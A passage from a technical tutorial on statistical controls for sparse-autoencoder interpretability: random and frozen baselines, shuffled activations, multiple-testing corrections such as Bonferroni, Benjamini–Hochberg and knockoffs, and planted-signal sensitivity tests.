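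This algebra no longer holds exactly in real transformers, because they have nonlinear steps. But each layer adds its output to a running total that began as the token's embedding, so traces of the token can survive through many layers. Even random embeddings give each token its own fixed vector. The noise control removed this property, and its naming scores fell to near chance.

Some evidence also suggests that random networks add apparent structure. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network, an SAE could describe the outputs with fewer active units than it needed to describe the original vectors equally accurately. In a test on artificial data, pure noise passed through such a network was almost as easy to describe sparsely as data built from real features. They did not establish how much each effect contributes in a full transformer.

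If inherited structure is the main reason, random weights should do worse where the input doesn't already contain the concepts. Chess may be such a case. A knight fork, for example, is a relation between several pieces, and no single symbol in the game record stands for it. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite this as a contrast with language, where a useful concept often has its own word.

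Part of the result may also come from the naming procedure. A feature that responds to one word is easy to name, and a scorer can easily pick out the passages that activate it, because most randomly chosen passages lack the word. A more abstract feature is harder to describe in a sentence. The naming score therefore favours the simple features that are common in random networks, and barely reflects the abstract features that distinguish a trained network.

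Chen found that the number of marks in stored fuzzing tests can reveal the answer. This flaw is a less likely explanation because Heap and colleagues also saw similar scores in the detection test, which uses no marks.

So a high average naming score is weak evidence that a network learned the features in question. Heap and colleagues' entropy measurements still suggest that SAEs find something more in trained models than in random ones. The EEG network BIOT is a starker case, since Zare's classifier separated Alzheimer's patients from healthy people equally well whether BIOT's weights were trained or random.

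### Freezing half of the dictionary

Randomising the network leaves the SAE free to learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse. They kept the trained language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and restricted the SAE in one of three ways:

- With a frozen decoder, each unit keeps a random direction throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
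- With a frozen encoder, each unit responds to a random pattern, and only its threshold and the decoder learn.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

In the main results, these baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for naming, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing.

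In sparse probing, the researcher picks the one unit whose average activation differs most between examples with and without a concept, then uses it to predict the concept. Guessing gives 0.5. In causal editing, the researcher copies unit values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages the success rate of the intended change and the share of other facts that stay the same.

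The main comparison uses whichever baseline scores best on each measure. The table gives the results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
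| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline comes close to the fully trained SAE on every task. The SAE with a frozen decoder does well at probing, which uses only the encoder, because its encoder was trained normally. It does much worse at editing, which uses the decoder's directions. The SAE with a soft-frozen decoder does better at editing than at probing.

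The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. The activations here have 2,304 dimensions, in which a random starting direction r is almost at right angles to any particular target direction f. Training can therefore move r to

0.8r + 0.6f

and stay within the limit. The new direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the target, where two random directions would typically have about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary target has practically no chance of lying within the limit of any starting direction. That is true, but a direction can lean a long way towards a target without reaching it.

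The editing scores fit this explanation. They rose from 0.562 with a completely frozen random decoder to 0.681 when the minimum similarity was 0.95, 0.712 when it was 0.90 and 0.728 when it was 0.80. Full training gave 0.720. Letting the directions change modestly was thus enough to recover the whole advantage of training, which suggests that learning them was useful. Korznikov and colleagues instead emphasise that between limits of 0.80 and 0.95, reconstruction suffered while probing and editing scores changed fairly little. They conclude that those scores can't show that the SAE found the right directions.

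Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 of probing and 20 of 30 of editing. Each version had only three runs, so the remaining comparisons could easily have missed a real difference.

In some settings, the editing test could also detect little difference between the fully trained SAE and the baselines. An edit that changes nothing would score 0 for the intended change and 1 for preserving the other facts, for an average of 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained SAE scored 0.512 and the matching baselines scored between 0.491 and 0.509. In one Llama setting, a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The near-equal scores in these settings reflect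 the limits of the test more than the quality of the SAEs.

The naming results are harder to explain away. Even with a frozen encoder, where each unit responds to a random pattern, about 30% of the sampled units had naming scores above 0.7. Many of the best-scoring units from the restricted SAEs responded to recognisable themes, such as words for kindness or terms for measurement. As with random networks, a plausible reason is that the activations already have so much structure that many arbitrary directions pick up something a person can name. Some of the 73,728 units will also match a theme by chance.

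Korznikov and colleagues present their results, including a test on artificial data with known features, as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reading the gap on each measure separately. Their table supports this advice, because the single headline figure for each measure doesn't show which part of the SAE was random.

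### Permuting the decoder

A permuted decoder needs no further training. The researcher takes a trained SAE and shuffles the decoder directions among its units, so that a unit for French text might now add the direction that belonged to a unit for dates. Every unit still activates on the same inputs.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used this control in an audit of six benchmarks from SAEBench, a standard set of tests. The SAE had about 16,000 units and came from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin built a version with random encoder weights and tuned a single threshold so that it had nearly as many active units on average as the original (124.5 against 124.7).

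Besides probing, naming and editing, the audit covered two benchmarks in which the researcher switches units off. One tests whether switching them off removes an unwanted association, such as a classifier's use of gender to guess a person's profession. The other tests whether switching them off damages the classifier for one profession more than the classifiers for others.

| Benchmark | Original SAE | Permuted decoder | Random encoder |
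|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, small set of tasks | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, 113 tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Naming | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Removing an association | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Damaging one classifier | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The permuted decoder necessarily scored the same as the original on both kinds of probing and on naming, because those tests use only the units' activations, which permuting the decoder doesn't change. A high naming score is therefore not evidence that a feature's direction is meaningful in the model.

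Scores on the other three benchmarks fell sharply. The drop from 0.046 to 0.004 is the least certain, because the original score had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs. The editing score of 0.290 is well below the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get, presumably because pushing the activations in the wrong directions also disturbs the facts that should stay the same.

Chanin advises against both benchmarks that switch units off, partly because at some settings their scores get worse the longer an SAE trains. Causal editing is therefore the only one of the six benchmarks that Chanin recommends and that detects a permuted decoder.

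The random encoder scored lower than the original on all six benchmarks, so each one does measure something that the SAE learned. But it still scored about 0.74 on both kinds of probing, so the baseline for probing in this setting is about 0.74. Against the guessing level of 0.5, even random weights would look like a weak but meaningful SAE.

Chanin's random encoder falls further behind in naming (0.694 against 0.790) than the baselines in the headline result from Korznikov and colleagues (0.87 against 0.90). The two findings are compatible because the encoder paired with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder was trained on hundreds of millions of tokens, while Chanin's had learned only one threshold. Naming depends on when a unit is active, so it makes sense that randomising the encoder lowers naming scores more than restricting the decoder does.

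### Shuffling the activations

Another control keeps the trained network but shuffles its activations. The researcher arranges the activation vectors as rows of a table, with one column per coordinate, and permutes each column independently. Each column keeps the same values, but two coordinates that were always high together are now high together only by chance. An SAE trained on the shuffled table can still find features in single coordinates, but the patterns across several coordinates are gone.

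Neeraj and Sarkar (2026) used this control and an untrained network in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* The Particle Transformer sorts jets (sprays of particles from high-energy collisions) into ten classes by what produced them, and represents each particle by 128 numbers. Neeraj and Sarkar trained SAEs with six combinations of size and sparsity on two of its layers, and did the same for both controls.

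Reconstruction error did not distinguish the trained network from its controls. The SAEs left 0.6% to 6.5% of the variance unexplained in the trained network, 0.6% to 3.7% in the untrained one, and 2% to 16% in the shuffled activations.

Replication was no better as a test. Researchers often take it as a good sign when a feature reappears in an SAE retrained from a different random start. In the earlier of the two layers, 6.0% of the trained network's features reappeared, compared with 21.9% of those from shuffled activations. Shuffling leaves the SAE little to learn except single coordinates, which reappear easily because they are the same in every run. High replication can therefore reflect how simple the features are rather than what the network learned.

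Two other measures did separate the trained network from its controls. For a causal test, Neeraj and Sarkar subtracted a feature's contribution from the activations and measured how much the network's scores for the ten classes changed. For an alignment test, they compared the feature's activation with known physical measurements, such as the mass of the jet or the number of particles in it. In the later layer, these percentages of features passed at p ≤ 0.05:

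| Test | Trained network | Shuffled activations | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal effect | 7.5% | 0.37% | 0.27% |
| Alignment with physics | 14.8% | 4.1% | 0.05% |

The alignment row shows why it helps to have both controls. The trained network has about 300 times as many aligned features as the untrained one, which reflects the effect of training. It has 3.6 times as many as the shuffled activations, which reflects what the patterns across coordinates add. The second ratio is smaller because single coordinates in the trained network already track physical quantities, and an SAE can still pick these up after shuffling removes the joint patterns.

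Features from one SAE are not independent, so consistency across SAEs is a better guide here than very small p-values. The trained network beat both controls on the causal test in five of the six combinations, and beat shuffled activations on alignment in four. After Neeraj and Sarkar corrected for the thousands of features they tried, no individual feature passed the tests for causal effect, alignment and replication together. Their evidence supports a claim about the trained network's features as a whole, but does not identify any particular feature as learned.

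### Why isotropic random directions are a weak control

If removing a feature changes a network's output, the researcher needs to know how much removing something else of the same size would have changed it. The obvious comparison is with a random direction, usually drawn isotropically, so that it is equally likely to point any way in activation space.

Neeraj and Sarkar planned a test that compares the effect of removing a feature with the effect of removing the same amount along each of 19 isotropic random directions. A feature passes if it has the largest effect of the 20, which should happen for 5% of ordinary features. When they ran the test on ordinary features, between 9% and 63% passed.

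Activations don't fill their space evenly. Suppose they have 128 coordinates, but the later layers use only 20. An isotropic direction has on average 20/128, or about 16%, of its squared length in those 20 coordinates, and the rest has no effect on the output. An SAE learns directions along which the activations vary, and the later layers are more likely to use those. Almost any SAE feature will therefore affect the output more than almost any isotropic direction, whether or not the feature represents anything in particular.

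The Particle Transformer is close to this example. At its last normalisation step, only 22 of 128 channels have non-negligible weights, and 17 principal components account for 99.99% of the variance.

Neeraj and Sarkar therefore replaced the control with directions that follow the shape of the data:

v ∝ Σ^(1/2) g

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much they vary in each direction, and g is a list of independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The formula stretches g, which is isotropic, along the directions in which the activations vary most. The second comparison set consisted of features from the SAEs trained on shuffled activations, chosen to be active about equally often. A feature had to beat both sets.

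Neeraj and Sarkar checked the revised test on features from the control SAEs, no more than 5% of which should pass. Comparison with the covariance-matched directions alone let through up to 9.5%. Using both comparisons lowered the rate to between 0.1% and 1.1%, so the test was now stricter than necessary. Under the original test, 58 features had passed all three criteria, but Neeraj and Sarkar no longer count any of them as established. They changed the rule after seeing it fail, which can steer a study towards a desired result, but they logged the change and validated it on the controls before applying it to the trained network.

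Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs with a frozen random decoder or encoder. Drawing the decoder's directions to match the covariance of the activations raised the explained variance from 43% to 57%, but doing the same for the encoder reduced it from 48% to 11%. Matching the covariance therefore doesn't always give the stronger baseline, so for each part they used the version that explained more variance.

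A random comparison should also match the size of the change. Neeraj and Sarkar switched off groups of features that tracked the same physical measurement and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from switching off 999 random groups. Switching off one group, related to the shape of the jet, lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, against 0.3 for the random groups. But that group had twice as much activation energy as the random groups, so the researchers did not count the result.

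Random directions can be a convincing control when they are well matched to the directions being tested. Neeraj and Sarkar removed all the information in the activations that a linear formula could use to predict a set of known physical measurements, and accuracy fell from 0.746 to 0.413. Removing random subspaces of the same dimension, drawn to follow the variation in the data, lowered it only to 0.699. The comparison makes it clear that the network relies on that information, although the individual features in its SAEs were not clear.

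### A task that separates learned and random dictionaries

The similar scores for random and trained SAEs could mean that dictionary learning achieves little, or that the usual tests are too easy. One way to tell is to run the same control on a harder task.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to match items that mean the same thing in different formal systems. For example, the same mathematical problem looks very different in the proof languages Lean 4 and Metamath. They ran each version through the language model Gemma-2-9B, converted the activations into SAE features, and ranked the candidates by how similar their features were. They gave more weight to rare features, since a feature that is active on every problem doesn't help identify the right match.

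A control replaced the SAE's encoder with a random one that had the same 131,072 units and almost the same number active per token, and kept the rest of the method. The learned dictionary was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks. Each is the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct match, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

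| Task | Learned, weighted by rarity | Random, weighted by rarity | Learned, unweighted | Random, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.661 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.156 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.898 | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.484 |
| Chinese to English terms | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.482 |
| NELL to DBpedia categories | 0.976 | 0.901 | 0.938 | 0.901 |

The large gaps in the first two columns are hard to explain if SAEs only repackage structure that any random projection would reveal. But the result depends on the task. The random dictionary does nearly as well on NELL and DBpedia, which are collections of facts whose categories often have similar names.

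Without the extra weight for rare features, the learned dictionary did worse than the random one on two of the four tasks in the table. A few learned features were active on nearly everything and dominated the comparison. One of them, named "mathematical or programming notation", was among the five largest contributors to 99% of the correct matches when Yang and colleagues recomputed them without weights. If they had tested only the unweighted version, they might have concluded that the SAE had learned little of use for matching, when it had learned useful features that the scoring rule obscured.

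Yang and colleagues added this control after their main results, but before running it they wrote down how they would interpret the outcome. If the random dictionary had come within noise of the learned one on at least half of the tasks, they would have credited the method's success to the rarity weighting rather than the learned dictionary. The control randomised only the encoder and kept the trained language model, so it is evidence that the dictionary needed to be trained. Testing whether an SAE on a random network could also match Lean 4 to Metamath would require the control that Heap and colleagues used.

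## How many features would qualify by chance

A control run produces scores that have nothing to do with the relation under study, but with thousands of candidate features, some will still be high by chance. In the audio example, a rule that lets through 1% of unrelated features passes about 41 of the 4,096. A researcher who finds 60 qualifying features therefore needs either an estimate of how many are false or a stricter rule that unrelated features rarely pass.

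These two aims correspond to two error rates. The familywise error rate is the probability that the pipeline reports at least one false feature. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported features that are false. Keeping the familywise error rate at 5% means that at least 95% of studies report no false features, but they may miss many real ones. Researchers can find more of the real features by keeping the FDR at 5% instead, if they accept a few false ones in a long list. If no feature is real, the two rates are equal, because every reported feature is then false.

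### Bonferroni and the smallest possible p-value

The simplest way to limit the familywise error rate is the Bonferroni correction. With M features and a chosen level α, the pipeline reports feature j only if

pⱼ ≤ α / M

Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, gives a short proof that the chance of at least one unrelated feature passing is at most α. Each unrelated feature passes with a probability of at most α/M, and there are at most M of them, so their separate chances sum to at most α. The chance that at least one passes is no greater than that sum. The proof holds however the features depend on one another.

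For 4,096 features and a level of 0.05, the limit is 0.05/4,096, or about 0.0000122. A p-value from m scrambles can't be smaller than 1/(m + 1), which is 0.001 for 999 scrambles, about 82 times the limit. To reach the limit, the researcher needs at least 81,919 scrambles, because m + 1 must be at least 4,096/0.05 = 81,920. With fewer, the pipeline returns zero whatever the recordings contain, even if a feature is strong in all 200 calls and inactive everywhere else.

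The same limit affects much smaller searches. *How to Evaluate Phase Differences between Trial Groups in Ongoing Electrophysiological Signals* warns that with 1,000 permutations, no result can remain significant after Bonferroni correction for more than 100 tests. The paper takes 1/2,000 as the smallest possible p-value. The formula that adds one would lower the limit to 50 tests.

Running 81,919 scrambles is practical when the score is only a difference between averages of stored activations, but usually not when every scramble requires refitting classifiers or using a language model to name features. Sometimes there are also too few possible label arrangements. With eight birds, four of them ill, there are only 70, so p can't go below 1/70 and no feature can pass the Bonferroni correction, however many scrambles are run.

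Computing p as b/m, without the added 1, can give p-values of zero, which Phipson and Smyth showed remain significant after any correction for multiple testing. Pooling the scrambled scores of all features would make the smallest possible p-value tiny, since 999 scrambles of 4,096 features in the audio example give about four million scores, but it requires every feature to have the same null distribution. Some early brain-imaging methods pooled scores across locations in the brain, and Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, call the assumption that all locations share a null distribution "untenable and often invalid". SAE features are unlikely to share one either. A feature that is active in 3% of windows usually has a noisier average than one that is active in half of them, so pooling would make its p-values too small.

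### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the FDR instead. The researcher chooses a target q, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k · q / M

where p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest. The pipeline then reports the k features with the smallest p-values.

If all M features were unrelated to the labels, about M · p of them would have a p-value of p or less. If k features do, the share of false ones among them is roughly M · p/k. The procedure picks the longest list for which this share is at most q. The guarantee holds if the features are independent or under some kinds of positive dependence.

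A feature can pass even if its p-value is above its limit. Hemerik gives an example with four p-values (0.007, 0.024, 0.030 and 0.185) and limits of 0.010, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.040. The second p-value is above its limit, but the third equals its limit, so a procedure of this type reports the first three.

The smallest possible p-value matters here too, but its effect depends on how many features reach it. With 999 scrambles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. At a target of 5%, k features tied at that value pass only if k × 0.05/4,096 is at least 0.001, so k must be at least 82.

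| Scrambles | Smallest p-value | Features that must tie there for any to pass | Can a single feature pass Bonferroni? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 820 | no |
| 999 | 0.001 | 82 | no |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 9 | no |
| 81,919 | 0.0000122 | 1 | yes |

Suppose the audio model has 30 features that respond to animal calls, and all 30 beat every one of 999 scrambles. About four unrelated features will also do so by luck, so 34 features will have the smallest possible p-value. The requirement is 82 at that p-value and rises at larger ones (164 at 0.002, for example), so the pipeline will almost certainly report nothing. With 9,999 scrambles, the same 30 features would all pass.

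The procedure is reasonable in the first case. If four of the 34 features are false, they make up about 12% of the list, well over the 5% target. The 999 scrambles can't distinguish the 30 real features from the four that qualified by chance.

Benjamini–Hochberg does not always let more through, though people sometimes describe it that way. If all of 1,000 tests are null, every detection is false, and a procedure with a valid 5% guarantee will report nothing at least 95% of the time. *Voxel-Based Dose–Toxicity Modeling for Predicting Post-Radiotherapy Toxicity*, a review of methods for medical images, describes 1,000 tests "under the null" in which the procedure might allow around 200 detections, about 10 of them false. That would require about 190 real effects, so the tests could not all be null.

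### Keeping the best score of each scrambled run

The maximum statistic avoids the resolution problem by comparing each real score with the best score from an entire scrambled run. For the audio example, it works like this:

1. Scramble the labels once and score all 4,096 features against the same scrambled labels.
2. Keep the highest score and discard the rest.
3. Repeat until there are 999 of these maxima.
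4. For each feature, count the maxima that are at least as high as its real score, add 1, and divide by 1,000.
5. Report the features for which the result is 0.05 or less.

As a formula, with Tⱼ for the real score of feature j and Mᵢ for the maximum of the i-th scrambled run,

pⱼ = (1 + number of i with Mᵢ ≥ Tⱼ) / (m + 1)

A feature passes if no more than 49 of the 999 maxima reach its score. The researcher doesn't divide 0.05 by 4,096, because each maximum is already the highest of 4,096 scores. In principle, 19 scrambles are enough for a result at the 5% level. The study of eight birds can also reach that level, since 1/70 is about 0.014.

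The method controls the familywise error rate because, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* states for brain images, a false positive occurs somewhere if and only if the maximum exceeds the threshold. When no feature is related to the labels, the highest score with the true labels is another draw from the distribution of scrambled maxima. When some features are related, the threshold still controls false positives among the others, because taking the maximum over all features instead of only the unrelated ones can only raise the threshold.

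Using the same scramble for every feature also preserves the correlations between them. If the 4,096 features were 40 groups of near-duplicates, the maximum from each scramble would be close to the highest of 40 scores, so the threshold would be lower, whereas a Bonferroni correction would still be based on 4,096 tests.

Hemerik compares Bonferroni with the maximum statistic by testing whether fuel economy is related to any of ten other measurements in five car models. Five cars can be ordered in 120 ways, and the smallest individual p-value is 2/120. Bonferroni multiplies this by ten to get 1/6, so no measurement passes at the chosen level of 0.1. The maximum statistic sets a correlation threshold of 0.931, and two measurements pass, with correlations of 0.953 and 0.941. On a larger dataset, the maximum statistic finds 74 relations and a refined version of Bonferroni finds 53.

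The scores have to be comparable across features. If the score is a raw difference in activation, and one feature's activations run into the tens while another's stay below 1, the first will set nearly every maximum and the second will never qualify. The error rate remains correct, but the search misses features with small activations. Winkler and colleagues recommend statistics such as Student's t, which divides a difference by its estimated error and so doesn't depend on the feature's scale.

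*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* applied the maximum statistic to raw differences in its random relabellings. None of the relabellings reached the highest real difference, which belonged to a feature other than the study's main one. The main feature's difference of 11.87 was also above the 5% threshold, since 95% of the scrambled maxima lay between 0.60 and 3.34. The test's weakness is that the researchers shuffled about 4,000 completions individually, although these came from only 40 prompts. Moving all the completions of a prompt together would have given a wider null distribution, for the same reason that calls from one bird have to move together.

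A threshold from very few scrambles is also unstable. With 19 scrambles, it is the highest of 19 maxima, and another 19 could give quite a different one. *The benefits of permutation-based genome-wide association studies* recalculated such a threshold 50 times at each of several settings from 100 to 5,000 permutations, and found that it varied less as the number of permutations grew.

### Estimating the false discovery rate from counts

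A researcher may prefer to keep the original qualifying rule and ask how much of its output is false. The direct estimate is

estimated FDR = mean number of qualifying features in scrambled runs / number in the real run

If the real run reports 60 features and the scrambled runs report 6 on average, the estimate is 6/60, or 10%.

This method works with almost any fixed rule, including one that tries many thresholds for each feature, as long as each scrambled run does the same. It doesn't need p-values for individual features, so the smallest possible p-value doesn't matter. The features also don't need to have the same null distribution, because the mean count is the sum of each feature's own chance of passing. The estimate is slightly too high because the scrambled runs give every feature a chance to pass falsely, including the real ones, but this hardly matters with 60 features out of 4,096.

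The spread of the counts across scrambled runs matters more than their mean. Suppose 19 of every 20 scrambled runs yield no features and the twentieth yields 120, because a large family of near-duplicates happened to fit the scrambled labels. The mean is still 6, but the 60 features found with the real labels could all have come from one such accident. That is far less likely if every scrambled run yields between 2 and 10 features. The researcher should therefore give the share of scrambled runs that yield at least 60 features along with the mean.

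The 10% is also an average over the list. If a stricter threshold leaves 40 features in the real run and 1 in the average scrambled run, the estimate for those 40 is 2.5%. The other 20 account for 5 of the 6 expected false features, so a quarter of them are probably false. Someone who picks one feature near the original threshold for further study is taking a much bigger risk than 10%.

"False" here means unrelated to the labels. The hiss feature would count as a true discovery because it is strong in the recordings with the most calls and is therefore related to the labels. The same division works with matched random windows instead of scrambles, and the estimate then includes features that respond only to the matched properties.

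### Knockoffs

The knockoff method adds negative controls to the dataset itself. For every feature, the researcher generates an artificial counterpart, called a knockoff, that imitates how the feature relates to all the others. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged. The knockoffs must also carry no further information about the labels once the original features are known.

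The researcher fits one model to the originals and knockoffs together. If βⱼ is the weight of feature j and β̃ⱼ that of its knockoff, the comparison is

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have W at or above t. For a target FDR of q, the threshold is the smallest t for which

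(1 + number with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

This fraction has the same form as the scrambled count divided by the real count, but it needs one fit instead of hundreds of reruns. It also has a resolution limit. The numerator is 1 even if no feature falls below −t, so a target of 10% requires at least ten features to pass together, and a dataset with nine perfect features gives a result of zero.

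Enkhbayar selected the film-review features this way in November 2025, in the first use of knockoffs on SAE features. The activations came from the fourth layer of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, and the data were 4,096 labelled sentences. Because the method needs more examples than features, Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 units. With a target of 10%, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 of the 512 had a W of −0.158 or lower.

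The guarantee depends on the knockoffs being good imitations of the real features. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, which copies only the features' averages and correlations. SAE activations have a different shape. One of the ten highest-ranked features was active in only about 5% of cases, whereas a Gaussian knockoff varies continuously and almost never equals zero. A model could treat the two differently even if neither helps predict the labels, and then W would no longer be equally likely to be positive or negative. Enkhbayar acknowledges the Gaussian stand-in in the abstract but describes the guarantee in the introduction as free of assumptions about normality. Running the whole procedure on scrambled labels would help check the guarantee. If it holds at 10%, no more than about one scrambled run in ten should report any features.

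An FDR of 10% is an average over repeated studies, so the share of false discoveries in any one list can be higher. It therefore doesn't support Enkhbayar's suggestion that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. The other 75% of the features aren't necessarily noise, because the method looks for information that a feature adds beyond the rest, and two near-identical sentiment features could both fail.

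These corrections also don't measure what a feature does in the network. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, applied Benjamini–Hochberg to tests of SAE features within each of several tasks. In an example they picked afterwards, Gemma-2-9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Switching off the top-ranked of 39 selected features barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

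### What no false passes in n runs establishes

A researcher who runs 20 negative controls and gets no qualifying features in any of them may conclude that the rule never gives false alarms. But if each control run has a probability r of reporting something, all n runs come out clean with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The exact 95% upper bound is the value of r for which that probability is 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

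For 0 of 20, the bound is 13.9%. A rule that gives a false alarm in one run in eight would still produce 20 clean runs about 7% of the time. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 clean runs, and getting it below 1% takes 299. For a large number n of clean runs, the bound is close to 3/n.

The same 20 runs can give both a p-value of 1/21, or 4.8%, for the real result and the 13.9% bound without contradiction. The p-value comes from ranking one real score among 20 scrambled ones. The bound concerns how often a fixed rule would fail in future control runs, and 20 runs provide less information about that rate.

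The bound depends on the number of runs, not the number of features, because all the features in a run share one set of scrambled labels and tend to pass or fail together. Twenty runs of 4,096 features contain 81,920 chances of a false pass, and mistakenly treating these as independent would give a bound of 0.0037% per feature.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* shows what can happen when researchers extend a control that found nothing. The researchers pushed a language model's activations along chosen directions while it wrote. When they suppressed three features at once, an automatic detector found meaningless codes in place of real content in 7 of 72 outputs, including recipes. To test whether any push of that size would do this, they tried five random directions, and the detector found such codes in 0 of 240 outputs. They put the upper bound on that rate at 1.6%, using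 the Wilson interval, which is approximate (the formula above gives 1.2%).

The researchers then tried 50 random directions, and the detector flagged 6 of 2,400 outputs, a rate of 0.25% with an upper bound of 0.54%. At that rate, 240 independent outputs would contain no flagged text about 55% of the time, so the first result was not unusual. When the researchers read the six flagged outputs, they found that three contained ordinary English in brackets, such as "fiscal year (FY)", two were repetitive loops, and one was borderline. The detector was therefore wrong about at least half of them. None of the seven outputs from the suppressed features contained ordinary English in brackets.

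Outputs from one direction aren't independent of each other, though, so for a claim about random directions in general, the first control had a sample of 5, not 240. The exact upper bound on the share of directions that ever trigger the detector is then 45%. In the larger control, 5 of the 50 directions triggered it at least once. The contrast with the suppressed features is still large. On the recipe prompt alone, the detector flagged 4 of 12 outputs with the features suppressed and 2 of 400 with random directions.

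### Permuted pairs across training runs

A much longer run of zeros comes from a study of November 2026. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several SAEs on the same layer of an image network, each from a different random start. Li paired every feature in one SAE with the feature in another whose direction was most similar, subject to each having only one partner. Li then removed each feature of a pair separately and compared the changes in the network's output. A pair passed if

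‖change from the match − change from the first feature‖² ≤ 0.25 × ‖change from the first feature‖²

where both sides add up over a set of images. In the three settings, which differed in network, layer or SAE size, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed. As a control, Li kept the same features but shuffled which match went with which feature. None of the 4,608 permuted pairs passed.

Those pairs aren't independent, because the control reuses 128 features per setting, each with partners in four other SAEs and under three permutations. Treating the pairs as independent would give an upper bound of 0.065% on the pass rate, while counting only the 384 features as independent gives about 0.8%. Both bounds are far below 10.5%, the lowest rate for matched pairs, so the conclusion that matching matters doesn't depend on the exact count. Li reports adding this control after seeing the main results.

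The harder question is whether a permuted pair could ever have passed. Li gives a formula for the same error at the layer where the features are removed:

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ measures how closely the two features' activations agree, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Whatever the value of r, the expression can fall to 0.25 only if c × ρ is at least 0.87. Two features picked at random from thousands will almost never be that similar. In principle, the later layers could still make the removal of any feature change the output in much the same way, but the control rules this out.

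However, this control is easy for a matched pair to beat. Li's control with random decoder directions is also easy to beat, and none of its 3,200 pairs per setting passed. Pairing each feature with its second most similar counterpart would be a stricter control, because those pairs could come close to passing.

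## Positive controls and tests of what a feature does

A pipeline that rejects every candidate passes every negative control, so negative controls can't show that a pipeline would find a real feature if there were one. They also can't show that an accepted feature does what its name suggests. A feature called "birdsong" may be strong whenever birds sing even though the network doesn't use it.

Researchers measure a pipeline's sensitivity by planting a known signal and checking whether the pipeline detects it. To find out what a feature does, they change it and measure the effect on the network's output.

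### Planting a known signal

Astronomers have used planted signals for years. They find many planets by the small dip in a star's light when a planet passes in front of it. To learn which planets their software would miss, they add artificial dips to real measurements and run the search again. *A systematic search for transiting planets in the K2 data* (2015) reports five such tests per star for 21,703 stars.

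For the audio example, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a signal, such as a synthetic call, and decide beforehand what will count as finding it.
2. Add it to copies of the recordings at random times, away from the labelled calls, and use those times as its labels. Make some copies with a faint signal, some with a louder one and some with none.
3. Rerun the whole pipeline on each copy, from the network's activations to the qualifying rule.
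4. Plot the share of planted signals that the pipeline recovers against their loudness.
5. Read off the weakest signal that it recovers reliably, for example at least 90% of the time. This is the detection limit.

With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Loudness relative to the background | Recovered, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No signal added | 0 |
| −5 decibels | 6 |
| 0 decibels | 38 |
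| +5 decibels | 81 |
| +10 decibels | 96 |
| +15 decibels | 97 |

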